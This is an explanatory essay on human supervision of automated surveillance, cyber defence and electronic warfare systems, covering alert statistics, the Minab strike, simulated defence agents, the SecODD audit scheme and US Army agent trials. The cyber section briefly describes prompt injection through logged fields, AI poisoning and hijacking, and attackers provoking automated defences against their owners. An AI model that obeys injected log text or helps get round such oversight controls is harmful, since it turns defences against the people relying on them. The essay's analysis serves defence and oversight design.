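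When a sensor is re-aimed, it stops watching the place it was pointed at before. If the system automatically sent a single close-up camera to each of the 547 alerts for two minutes, the camera would be busy for 18 hours a day and spend nine-tenths of that time on the wrong vehicles. The supervisor may do better by choosing a few alerts herself, or by telling the system never to take the camera off a particular bridge.

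Requiring a second source is more effective. Suppose a radio receiver confirms 90% of the real launchers that the camera detects and 10% of the false alarms. The 547 alerts fall to 93, and the share that are correct rises from 9% to 46%. But the army now misses about seven launchers a day rather than two or three, because the receiver can't confirm a launcher that keeps its radio off. The launcher may also drive away while the army waits for the second source.

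The calculation assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently. That assumption is false for two cameras looking at the same wooden decoy, or two reports that rely on the same old database entry. An independent source can be worth a long wait when the consequences are large enough, as in 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely indicated an American missile launch.

Withdrawing a report is the supervisor's last resort. She has to reach everyone who has it, including people who got it second-hand, before they act on it. A radio call can turn back a patrol that is still on its way. If someone has copied the report into a database of targets, the copy may stay there for years after she withdraws the original. Frequent withdrawals may also lead readers to ignore good reports along with the bad.

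### Targets that never reach the screen

All of these powers except the threshold require something for the supervisor to respond to. When the software misses a launcher, no box appears, and her screen looks the same as if the road were empty.

In the example, 49,453 vehicles a day pass without an alert, and two or three of them are launchers. If she checked these vehicles at random, she would have to look at about 20,000, on average, to find each launcher, which would take 660 hours. Checking the alerts more carefully would not find the missed launchers, because they aren't among the alerts.

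At the NGA, software also influences which images an analyst opens. "The computer's already helping me to know which images to look at," Baker said, according to MeriTalk. If the software wrongly ranks an image as uninteresting, the analyst who might have noticed the mistake may never open it.

The prototype that the Software Engineering Institute built in 2018 could monitor in real time whether the on-the-loop system was operating correctly. Such checks can find a crashed program or a blurred camera, but not a launcher that a working detector failed to recognise, unless someone knows from another source that it was there. Without that information, the army may learn of the miss only when the launcher fires. The army could test the detector by driving some of its own trucks through the area and counting how many the software flags.

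Relying on software may also make people worse at finding what it misses. *Human-On-The-Loop*, a 2020 article by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues at the NGA and MITRE, a research organisation, argues that analysts develop their skill by looking systematically at a great deal of imagery, and that if they process less of it, they become less sensitive to faint signs that a machine cannot detect. Its main analogy is with London taxi drivers, who have more grey matter than bus drivers in a part of the brain used for navigation. That suggests that practice matters for spatial skill, but the taxi driver research did not test whether analysts miss more when they look at less imagery.

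Arthur and colleagues nevertheless favoured putting humans on the loop, provided people keep the work that depends on context. A detector can count the trucks outside a warehouse, but an analyst who has followed the town for years might know that they come every harvest. In 2026, Markham was still presenting AI as a way to get information to analysts faster, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* noted that algorithms remained limited in interpreting context.

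### How an error does its harm later

American policy on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed systems, but a surveillance mistake can still kill people if someone acts on it. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes US Army exercises in which soldiers used the Maven Smart System to find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out unlawful or invalid ones, rank the rest, and assign them to units that fired. The soldier who fires is several steps removed from the surveillance image and probably doesn't know how uncertain the first identification was.

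Suppose the detector gives a vehicle a score of 62%. The supervisor sees a yellow box and judges that the vehicle is probably a launcher. Her report lists "one probable launcher". A planner then enters "launcher" in a table with no column for doubt, so the uncertainty is lost even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

Passing the confidence score along helps only if the score matches how often the system is right. According to Military Times, in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

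The rarity of targets can produce a similar gap by itself. Suppose engineers train software on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, and 90% of the vehicles it scores at 90% in that mixture are launchers. Those are odds of 9 to 1. In a province with 999 other vehicles for every launcher, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of less than 1%. A supervisor who reads "90%" on her screen should therefore ask what mixture of vehicles the score is based on.

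A warning can also fail to reach the person who needs it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval installation, on land that had once been part of the installation.

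The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

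The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, reports that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings at the school for years. Officials familiar with the inquiry also blamed the strike on compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The military was using Maven to plan the campaign, but the published reporting doesn't establish that AI chose the school on its own. Former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame.

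For a supervisor, how much of the error was human and how much was machine matters less than what happened to the warning. Somebody had noted the problem nearly seven years earlier, but the note was never copied from one database to the other, and a perfect detector would not have fixed that. Some targeting experts have proposed that software compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send any disagreement to a person. This would add another queue of alerts to review, though probably a short one compared with the number of vehicles on a road.

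### Camouflage and decoys

Opponents try to make detectors fail. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked well against large offensives whose vehicles are in the open. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate for drones rather than wide-area cameras, but he has reason to know and no commercial reason to understate how well the technology works.

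Camouflage is particularly dangerous for a supervisor because it hardly changes what she sees. If it cut detection of the fifty launchers from 95% to 45%, the number missed each day would rise from 2.5 to 27.5. The number of alerts would fall only from 547 to 522, because nearly all of them were false alarms. A public holiday could easily cause the same 5% drop.

Decoys, by contrast, add alerts. If the enemy put out 500 cheap imitation launchers and the software flagged 95% of them, the supervisor would have 475 more alerts and nearly 16 more hours of review. She would at least notice the longer queue, but her natural response, raising the alert threshold to shorten it, would hide more of the real launchers and leave the most convincing decoys on her screen.

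### Watching everyone

To find 50 launchers, the system in the example follows 49,950 other vehicles every day. Their drivers are going to work, to a clinic or to a lover's house. A camera that can trace a bomber's car back to his home can also trace any of these drivers to theirs.

Militaries can answer that they have to watch civilians to avoid attacking them. Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than being able to distinguish combatants from non-combatants. This argument is strong in a war, since a force that watches less will not necessarily shoot less. It is a weaker reason for keeping records of everyone's movements after the search is over, or for using the same methods at home.

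The Pentagon has also argued, in effect, that the law should set the limit. According to CSIS, the Pentagon asked Anthropic, whose Claude model the Maven Smart System uses, to accept "any lawful use" of the model and drop terms that restricted mass domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. An "any lawful use" rule has some merit because it leaves elected legislators in charge rather than a contractor, but it offers no protection where the law does not yet address what the cameras can do.

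The supervisor can do little to protect privacy. When she rejects an alert about a bread van, the van's track stays in the recording. The driver's privacy depends on rules about how long the system keeps tracks and who may search them. A strict time limit would also stop analysts from tracing a journey that a bomber made a month before his attack.

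## What does the supervisor of automated cyber defence do?

The supervisor of automated cyber defence mostly reviews actions that software has already taken on her own side's network. She can reverse many of the software's mistakes, which gives her an advantage over her colleague in surveillance. How much she can safely let the software do before she reviews it depends on which actions she can reverse, how quickly, and whether an attacker can trigger them on purpose.

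### From the alert to the repair

The work has five steps, and software can do any of them. When the supply-office computer starts sending files to an unfamiliar address, detection software compares the computer's behaviour with known attacks and with its usual pattern, and raises an alert. Sorting software merges duplicate alerts, ranks the rest and discards those that look harmless. Investigation finds which program opened the connection, who was logged in, and whether other computers have contacted the same address. Containment disconnects the computer from the network. Repair removes the intruder's software or reinstalls the computer from a clean copy, changes any passwords the intruder may have seen, and reconnects it.

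The supervisor hears about false alarms much sooner than missed intrusions. If the software isolates the supply office by mistake, the clerks phone within minutes. If it discards the alert about a real intruder, she gets no call and her screen shows nothing wrong, as with the missed rocket launcher. If she adjusts the software until the complaints stop, she will probably make it less sensitive, and she will think she has improved it.

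### Scripts, trained agents and language models

The simplest automatic defence is a fixed script, which security teams call a playbook. It might isolate any computer that renames more than 500 files in a minute, since ransomware renames files as it encrypts them. The supervisor can read the script beforehand and know exactly what it will do. But the script will also isolate computers in an office that is moving its files to a new server.

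An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such list of rules. It plays thousands of scored rounds against a simulated attacker, and training gradually makes it more likely to choose actions that score well. Training produces a large set of numbers, which are used to turn what the agent observes into a probability for each action it could take. A supervisor can't read those numbers as she would a script, so she has to judge the agent by its behaviour.

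An agent built on a language model reads alerts and logs as text, makes a plan, and uses other software to carry it out. Most of the US Army's new agents appear to be of this kind. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Army's team builds both agents and "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Army product manager Wayne Sok asks vendors how they will limit the fees for the text such models process.

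The supervisor can give this agent instructions in English and ask it why it acted. But its answer may be plausible without giving the actual cause, and it may respond differently to the same alert the next time. A designer can reduce the risk by letting the model choose among tested scripts instead of writing its own commands. The supervisor then knows every action the agent could take, but not which one it will choose.

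### What agents have learned in simulation

Most public evidence about trained agents comes from simulators. The best-known simulators are from the CAGE challenges, competitions in which entrants' software defends a simulated network. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme has built its own training simulator, PrimAITE.

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified version of the second CAGE challenge. The basic network has 16 machines in three parts, for users, business systems and operations. A simulated attacker looks for weak machines, takes them over and tries to disrupt services. The defending agent can monitor machines, remove malware, set up decoys, or restore a machine to its original state. Each side takes one action per turn.

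The agent loses points every turn under this rule:

**penalty = 0.1 × (compromised hosts − 1) + compromised servers + 1 if the agent restores a machine + 10 if the attacker disrupts one**

A perfect score is zero. Restoring an ordinary computer loses the agent one point but prevents the loss of a tenth of a point each turn, so it takes ten turns to make up the penalty, compared with one turn for a server. The agent therefore has little reason to restore an ordinary computer near the end of a game, unless the attacker is about to use it to reach something else.

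The restoration penalty represents a turn of lost service and is the same for every machine. On a real base, restoring the server that directs fuel to aircraft would disrupt operations far more than restoring a clerk's laptop. Whoever designs the scoring therefore makes many decisions that a supervisor might have assumed were hers.

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to change an agent's priorities without training it again. They took three important servers, which handled logins, a database and a website, out of the score, so that the agent had no direct reason to protect them. They trained it for 500,000 steps in games of 200 turns. Then they blended its choices with those of a second policy that favoured the three servers:

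**blended policy = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × second policy**

Suppose the trained policy gives a 60% chance to cleaning a laptop and 10% to restoring the login server, while the second policy gives them 10% and 70%. With α at 0.5, the chances become 35% and 40%, so restoring the login server becomes the more likely choice. In the adaptive version of the method, the software switches between the two policies as the attack develops.

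The blending still worked on networks of up to 61 machines and against different attackers, whereas changing the score during training failed badly on the larger networks. The more the agent favoured the new priorities, the more of its original score it lost, and the loss grew at an increasing rate. A supervisor could use α to adjust the agent's priorities in the middle of an attack, for instance when an airfield suddenly needs its database above all else. But the experiment had no supervisor, and it did not test whether a person under pressure would choose a sensible value.

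The simulator leaves out much of what makes supervision hard. Attackers and defenders take turns, so neither can be too slow. The attacker used in training switches at random between two fixed policies and doesn't study the defender. The simulator also has no users to report disruption, such as fuel deliveries stopping. The agent has about 11 possible actions for each machine, or 178 on the small network and 673 on the largest. At that rate, it would have more than a million on a network of 100,000 machines. These games are good evidence that an agent can learn a sensible sequence of defensive moves, but a commander can't use them to estimate how often it would isolate the wrong computer on her base.

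### Which actions can wait for review?

An action is a good candidate for automation if a person can easily undo it. The table lists six common actions, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Action | How the supervisor undoes it | What she can't get back | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log more detail | Stops the logging | Storage space and some privacy | Act without review |
| Block an outside address | Removes the block | Messages lost in the meantime | Act first, and let the block expire |
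| Suspend an account | Reactivates it | Work the user missed | Act first, review within minutes |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnects it | Whatever it should have done meanwhile | Act first for laptops, ask first for vital servers |
| Shut down a service | Restarts it and everything that depends on it | Unsaved data and missed orders | Ask first |
| Alter a physical process | Sometimes she can't | Spilled fuel or a damaged pump | Ask first, except for emergency stops that engineers built in |

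The order depends on the target as well as the action. Blocking a single address usually does little harm, but blocking one through which three thousand soldiers connect does much more harm than isolating a laptop. An action can also destroy the means of undoing it, for example by suspending the only administrator who can reactivate accounts or isolating the supervisor's own computer. Isolation software should therefore leave open a protected connection through which the defenders can reach the machine.

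Undoing an action also takes time, during which harm accumulates. Let *h* be the harm per hour of a mistaken action, *R* the time until somebody reviews it, *U* the time needed to undo it, and *K* any permanent harm. The harm from one needless action is then

***F* = *h* × (*R* + *U*) + *K***

This is the *F* in the earlier comparison between acting first and waiting for approval. Suppose the supply office loses one hour of work for each hour a mistaken isolation lasts, with no permanent harm, and loses nine hours if the system waits for approval during a real attack. If the analyst reviews the isolation after ten minutes and takes five to reverse it, *F* is a quarter of an hour. Acting first is then better if more than about 3% of alerts are genuine. But if she is busy with new alerts and the computer stays disconnected for ten hours, *F* is ten, and more than 53% would have to be genuine.

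So acting first and reviewing later is a sound policy only if the review comes soon. A commander who cuts the review staff makes the software more harmful, even if its detector stays the same. The formula also suggests the order in which to review actions. If the software blocks an address at 08:00, isolates a laptop at 08:05 and isolates the fuel server at 08:10, the supervisor should look at the fuel server first, because the harm there grows fastest. A screen that lists the oldest item first would lead her to look at the fuel server last.

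An automatic expiry limits *R* even if she never looks. If each block ends after thirty minutes, a mistake can't last all weekend. But a real attacker can also come back then, so the software needs to check again before it lifts the block.

### Turning the defence against its owner

An attacker who knows how a defence responds can turn that response against the defender. For example, many systems suspend an account after several wrong passwords. Suppose a headquarters has 2,000 accounts and suspends each one after five failures. An attacker can lock out the whole headquarters without breaking into any account. He needs only the user names, which often follow a pattern such as initial and surname. At 50 guesses a second, the required 10,000 attempts take 200 seconds.

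An attacker can also send traffic with a forged return address so that the software blocks a friendly server. To get the defenders to isolate a machine, he can leave a harmless file on it that resembles known malware. If a language model reads the logs, he can write text into a logged field, such as a device name, in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction.

An attacker might also tamper with the defence itself. Brian Hermann, who runs cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates Pentagon networks, told MeriTalk that if an AI "gets poisoned somehow", the response will go wrong. Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from. He also worried that adversaries might hijack the AI's decisions. Sok, the Army product manager, told DefenseScoop that vulnerable agents roaming a network would give attackers more to attack.

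Simple safeguards have weaknesses that an attacker can use. If the software stops after 20 isolations and asks permission to continue, the attacker can provoke 20 false ones before starting the real attack. If it never isolates vital servers, those servers become the best place to hide. Requiring two independent signs of intrusion is better, because the attacker then has to fake both, but it delays the response to a real intruder who shows only one.

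Making the automated response milder often works better than making it harder to trigger. When many logins fail, the software can slow them down or ask for further proof of identity instead of suspending the accounts. The real officers can then still log in, with some annoyance, and the attacker gains little by triggering the defence.

The supervisor is most useful here for noticing patterns that no single action reveals, such as that every system isolated in the past ten minutes belongs to the same air squadron. Turning off only the rule the attacker is exploiting would be safer than the obvious response of turning off all automatic containment, which may be what he wants. She can do this only if the designers gave her a separate switch for each rule and her screen shows which rule caused each action.

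### SecODD

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a South Korean proposal, is meant to turn these precautions into conditions that an auditor can check. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. A carmaker might certify a car to drive itself only on motorways in dry weather. Similarly, an organisation would state in advance where, when and how its defensive agent may act.

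The authorised scope has four dimensions: the kind of machine or account, the time, the sensitivity of the data, and the response. In one example, an agent may isolate office computers during normal supervised operation, needs approval from two people to isolate a customer-facing service, and is forbidden to revoke all the organisation's passwords. The scope can widen temporarily under conditions set beforehand, such as strong evidence of ransomware.

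Within this scope, the agent is always in one of four states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it acts by itself if someone can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes serious actions that people authorised beforehand and must review afterwards. In the halted state, it stops and keeps only minimal powers.

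For a supervisor, the most useful part of Kang and colleagues' proposal is its measure of whether she could have intervened. This "intervention probability" is the chance that a qualified person can complete an override within a set time limit. An organisation would estimate it from drills, records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, and tests of the override controls.

Suppose supervisors complete 188 of 200 drills within a one-minute limit. The probability of a fast enough override is then 94%, just below the suggested standard of 95%. If they passed 148 of 150 drills by day and 40 of 50 at night, the probability is nearly 99% by day but only 80% at night, when an attacker may well prefer to strike. Kang and colleagues' definition allows for this difference because it lets the probability vary with time and the agent's state.

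They also require staff to have rehearsed how to undo every reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority until it passes a new test. An operator must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels, because an attacker on a compromised network may control one of them.

The logs have to be where the agent cannot rewrite them. They record the alert, the versions of the model and rules, the agent's confidence, its commands and any override. After an accident, an investigator could then tell whether the agent went outside its scope, whether a person could have stopped it, and whether a safeguard had failed. Kang and colleagues combine the answers in a score:

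***L* = *a* × (1 if the action was out of scope) + *b* × (1 − intervention probability) + *c* × (1 if a safeguard failed)**

The people setting the policy choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. A higher score means that the organisation that deployed the agent bears more of the responsibility. The score doesn't set damages, and meeting all the requirements would not give anyone legal immunity.

Kang and colleagues try the scheme on two invented accidents. In the first, staff are moving files as planned, but an agent mistakes the bulk renaming for ransomware and isolates the server, disrupting a service for customers. The logs, override and recovery all pass the audit, but nobody had given the agent information about the move, so its action was outside the authorised scope. In the second, clocks drift during maintenance and one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failures for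 an attack and revokes passwords across the organisation before anyone can review the decision.

These audits show how the rules would apply to an accident, but not whether the rules prevent accidents, because Kang and colleagues did not test the rules on a working network. They mention the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a sign that security software can itself bring down services, though they note that a mistaken isolation did not cause it.

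The first invented accident also shows how hard it is to sort actions into categories. In it, the agent freezes an account that a program uses on a critical server. Kang and colleagues treat the agent as being in the reversible state, but elsewhere they give almost the same action as an example of the high-impact state. A busy administrator will surely classify actions inconsistently too if the people who designed the categories do.

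Their fallback rules create another problem. When the agent lacks current information about planned changes, it returns to proposing actions, and when it detects a clock fault, it either does the same or halts. These rules would have prevented both accidents. But an attacker who can disturb the clocks or block the list of planned changes could switch off automatic containment before breaking in. The fallback is safe only if a person is ready to take over at once, so an organisation should require a high intervention probability before relying on it.

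### What does the US Army let its agents do?

The US Army is the best public example of a military deciding how far to release such agents. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people who build AI agents and train each one to do a human cyber specialist's job. By October, the team had planned a complete cyber protection team of agents. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents first work in an isolated test network, and staff check and retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the Pentagon network.

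Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said on 12 October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026). Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, writes that personnel watch the agents perform routine tasks and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

Eubank may be using "in the loop" loosely. He also said that each team of agents checks in with a human team daily and that people check its work. This could mean that people approve every action, monitor the agents live, or only read the log each evening. It is unclear from the public accounts which arrangement applies to which task, or whether a supervisor could still stop a task that the board releases.

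Eubank said that no agent had strayed yet, and credited the command's tight limits. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what the agents would do with more freedom, because people restrict and watch them so closely that they have had few chances to stray. According to Ceder, Eubank also told the conference that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. A supervisor would need to know how many errors the agent's work contained and how long it took someone to check it.

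DISA was similarly cautious in June. Hermann said the Pentagon was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale, because it did not yet know how to be confident in them or accredit them. Yet he has long wanted to automate 75% to 80% of what a defensive operator does each day, and he argued that adversaries' use of AI made it impossible to keep a person in the loop for everything.

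Hermann proposed a gradual path in which AI would first write response rules for people to approve, and later some rules would take effect as soon as the AI proposed them. Even in the first stage, people give up control over individual responses, because approving a rule means approving everything it will do. A person who approves a rule on Monday is no longer in the loop when it isolates 40 computers on Thursday night, and may be asleep.

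Eubank has argued for going further. "It's not just about augmenting the human," he said in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), warning that the Army would fall further behind if it stopped there. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that attackers will use AI whatever rules the Army adopts. Like the earlier argument from speed, this is a better reason to automate quick, reversible containment than to automate the whole chain.

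The Army is now paying for a trial of automatic responses through Project Griffin. The project's solicitation, published in August, describes the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. When suspicious behaviour crosses a threshold, IRON would assess the context and send commands to existing security tools, for example to isolate a machine or block traffic. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* says IRON must also open or update a service ticket for every action, which gives the supervisor a record to review.

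The solicitation asks for several supervisory controls, according to DefenseScoop. Administrators must be able to set and adjust the confidence IRON needs for each level of response. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an undo function must reverse commands that the agents have already sent. The Army needs both to prevent further isolations and reconnect computers that have already been isolated. IRON's seven permitted functions vary greatly in how easy they are to undo, from temporary firewall blocks, which take a moment to remove, to patches for flaws, which may take days to remove if they break an old logistics program.

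More than 100 companies applied. The Army announced two winners on 26 October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. They were Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million. That is a small sum for a military programme. The awards show that the Army wants to test autonomous responses, but they don't show that it has begun to rely on them.

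The supervisor's workload depends on the accuracy of the alerts that IRON receives. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports Pugh's claim that the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. If he meant that it catches 90% of attacks, the figure doesn't measure false alarms. If he meant that 90% of its alerts are genuine, a system that acted on 500 alerts a day would act against its own side 50 times a day. A supervisor could manage that many mistakes if each one only blocked an address, but not if each one caused a shutdown.

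Pugh has suggested that human oversight might remain the Army's default in peacetime, but that a wave of attacks might justify a lower threshold for letting agents act, according to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*. Delay does more harm during such a wave, but that is also when the opponent has the strongest reason to provoke the defence into harming its own side and supervisors have the least time to notice. If the Army intends to loosen the limits in war, it would need to rehearse with the looser limits in peacetime, including against people trying to trick the agents.

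## What does the supervisor of an electronic warfare system do?

An electronic warfare supervisor has most of her influence before her system transmits anything. She decides which signals it may jam, where, for how long and with how much power. Once it is running, she can change those limits or switch it off, but she can rarely judge individual transmissions. She often can't tell whether the jamming is working.

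Electronic support finds and identifies emissions, electronic attack jams or deceives, and electronic protection keeps a force's own radios, radars and navigation working. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) defines protection as covering the effects of both friendly and enemy transmissions, because a jammer can easily disrupt the force that owns it. Protection can be as simple as lowering an antenna, but some of it is automatic. In 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine described a Pentagon prototype called OSCAR, in which AI would move radios to the best available frequency as congestion or jamming changed.

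### From a pulse to a response

Suppose a brigade is moving through a valley with jammers on its vehicles and drones. Twenty radars are operating within range, each sending 1,000 pulses a second, so the brigade's receivers pick up 1.2 million pulses a minute. They record each pulse's time of arrival, frequency, duration, strength and direction. A person looking at one pulse a second, working nonstop, would need about two weeks to get through one minute's pulses.

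Software sorts the pulses by emitter. It groups those with similar frequencies and directions, then looks for regular gaps between them. Pulses that arrive at 0, 300, 1,000, 1,300, 2,000 and 2,300 microseconds might come from two radars that each transmit every 1,000 microseconds, or from one radar that alternates between gaps of 300 and 700. If the software picks the wrong explanation, it will report a radar that doesn't exist or overlook one that does.

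It then identifies each emitter, usually by comparing the signal with a library of known ones, and selects a response. Noise jamming masks a radar's echo with a stronger random signal. Deception sends back an altered copy of the radar's pulse. If an aircraft's jammer delays the copy by ten microseconds, the radar shows a false aircraft 1.5 kilometres behind the real one. Sometimes the best response is not to transmit, since any transmission helps the enemy locate the jammer.

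A jammer generally can't detect a weak signal on the frequency it is jamming, so after transmitting it pauses briefly to listen and check the result, then starts the cycle again. The whole cycle may take a fraction of a second. The supervisor sees a summary, perhaps "missile radar, north-east, jamming", which doesn't show how the software sorted the pulses or how close the second-best match was.

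### Known and unknown signals

ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, explained in 2021 that a receiver that alerted the crew to every L-band signal would sound almost continuously, because radars, radios, broadcasters and navigation satellites all use that band. A programmer therefore gives the receiver a library of particular waveforms to recognise, such as those of a radar tracking an aircraft. The receiver continues to recognise each waveform until somebody changes its library entry.

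With a library of known signals, the supervisor can look up how the system should respond to each one. This makes the system more predictable, though less so than a fixed script in cyber defence. The library doesn't cover signals that nobody has recorded, so armed forces keep some radar settings unused in peacetime to prevent opponents from adding them to their libraries.

"Cognitive" systems use machine learning to deal with such signals. In the early 2010s, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, pursued the idea in two programmes, BLADE for countering radio networks that adapt to jamming and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures for countering unfamiliar radars. ADBR gives a simple example of how the learning might work. Over several flights, a receiver detects that an L-band signal is sometimes followed by one in the higher X-band, and that the aircraft's jammer and countermeasures come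 on each time this happens. The L-band radar belongs to a missile battery and is searching, while the X-band radar may be about to guide a missile. The receiver learns to treat the sequence as dangerous and an L-band signal alone as fairly harmless. It could eventually trigger the countermeasures without alerting the pilot.

In this example, the receiver learns when the aircraft reacted, not when it was in danger or whether the reaction worked. If the battery tracks the aircraft in L-band and then fires a heat-seeking missile, the X-band signal never comes, and what the receiver learned leads it to take no action.

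A related problem, according to ADBR, is that systems learn mostly from how opponents behave in peacetime, because armed forces spend far more time at peace than at war. Sue Robertson, an electronic warfare specialist, told the magazine that detailed analysis often found that cognitive systems, especially those for electronic support, performed worse than industry had led people to expect. The systems have probably improved since 2021, but public data on their errors remain scarce.

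The latest public tests come from the companies that make the equipment. In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* ("Drones have begun to make decisions without a human") relayed an announcement by the American firms L3Harris and Shield AI that they had flown drones which found and countered emitters without human involvement, using a small payload that helped to recognise unknown sources. The companies said this considerably shortened the time between detecting a threat and acting on it. A supervisor would also want to know how often the drones chose the wrong emitter and whether anyone on the ground could have stopped them.

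One compromise is to restrict how the system may use what it learns. In flight, it could try several approved jamming techniques against an unknown signal and keep the one that seems to work best. Analysts would check the result before anyone copied it to other aircraft. A mistake would then affect one mission instead of the whole fleet.

### Setting the limits

The table lists the main controls and who handles them in a US Army unit. The times are rough estimates because armed forces publish very few figures.

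| Control | Who sets it | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Signal library | Intelligence staff supply the data, and the unit reprograms its equipment | Minutes to load an existing entry, days or longer to record, analyse and test a new one |
| Restricted frequencies | A spectrum manager compiles the list from requests by units and intelligence staff | Seconds to load on a connected jammer, hours to agree and distribute |
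| Bands, power, area and duration | The electronic warfare officer plans them for each mission | Seconds over a working link, otherwise whenever someone can reach the crew |
| Emission silence | Operations staff order it | Seconds to minutes |
| Cease order | Whoever holds authority over the jamming | Seconds over a working link |

According to the U.S. Army manual, commanders usually delegate control of electronic attack to the lowest level that has awareness of the electromagnetic surroundings, positive control of the jammer, and the ability to monitor and correct its transmissions. These conditions cover a supervisor's information and means, and the delegation gives her authority, but they don't include the remaining requirement, time. An officer could meet all three conditions and still be far too slow to correct a jammer that changes its signal every few milliseconds.

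The restricted frequency list is fast enough, because the jammer can check it before every transmission. The list has three categories. *Control Mechanisms*, a US Army training text, says that nobody may jam taboo frequencies for any reason, though a commander can limit the ban to certain periods. Distress channels are a typical example. Protected frequencies are those that friendly forces use or plan to use in an operation. Guarded frequencies are enemy frequencies that friendly intelligence is listening to. Jamming one stops the enemy from communicating on it but also ends the eavesdropping, so the intelligence staff have to estimate whether jamming or listening is worth more.

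An opponent who works out which frequencies are taboo has a good reason to use them. The supervisor can ask for permission to jam them, but doing so may also block the distress calls that the ban protects. A list of frequencies also can't distinguish between two users of the same frequency. Many small drones, for example, share a band with ordinary Wi-Fi, such as a nearby clinic's.

Power and position matter just as much. In open ground with similar antennas, the strength of the jamming at a receiver, compared with the signal that the receiver's user wants to hear, is roughly

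**jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ radio power) × (distance to radio ÷ distance to jammer)²**

Suppose an enemy soldier is listening to a 5-watt radio two kilometres away. A jammer ten kilometres from him needs 125 watts for its signal to arrive as strongly as the radio's. Now suppose a friendly soldier five kilometres from the jammer is using the same frequency and the same kind of radio to talk to a colleague two kilometres away. The jamming reaches him four times as strongly as his colleague's signal, so the jammer does more damage to its own side than to the enemy.

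Turning down the jammer's power doesn't solve this. At a quarter of the power, the jamming is still as strong as the signal the friendly soldier is trying to receive, but only a quarter as strong as the signal the enemy is trying to receive. According to the Army manual, an attack below a minimum power is less likely to have the desired effect. The supervisor would do better to move the jammer forward, use an antenna that points away from the friendly soldier, or give him another frequency.

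She also limits how long the jamming lasts. The enemy can locate a jammer by its signal, and officers following the Army manual plan the duration partly so that the equipment survives. Emission silence goes further by stopping some or all of the brigade's transmissions, which makes the brigade harder to find but can leave people exposed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American vehicles carried jammers to block the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, and a convoy that switched off its jammers to hide would have lost that defence.

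The supervisor can give a cease order for problems that the limits don't prevent. *Control Mechanisms* describes central on-off control, which lets a commander start or stop jamming immediately. A manual by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011) has procedures for two such orders, "cease buzzer" and "cease music". In American military code, "buzzer" means jamming communications and "music" means jamming radar, so an officer can stop one and leave the other running. Radioing forty jammer crews in turn, at fifteen seconds each, would take ten minutes. A single broadcast would immediately reach every crew that could hear it.

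### If jamming blocks the cease order

A jammer may not receive its supervisor's order to cease. Its own signal can drown out the radio that carries the order, especially if the two antennas are on the same vehicle, and the enemy may be jamming that radio as well. *The Joint Restricted Frequency List*, from an older US Army manual, deals with part of the problem by making the frequency for the cease order taboo, so friendly jammers must avoid it. This protects the order from friendly jamming if little power spills over from neighbouring frequencies, but it does not prevent enemy jamming.

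A jammer can also briefly stop transmitting at set times to receive orders. An enemy who finds the pattern can communicate during those gaps, so the timing should vary in a way that only the supervisor's equipment can predict.

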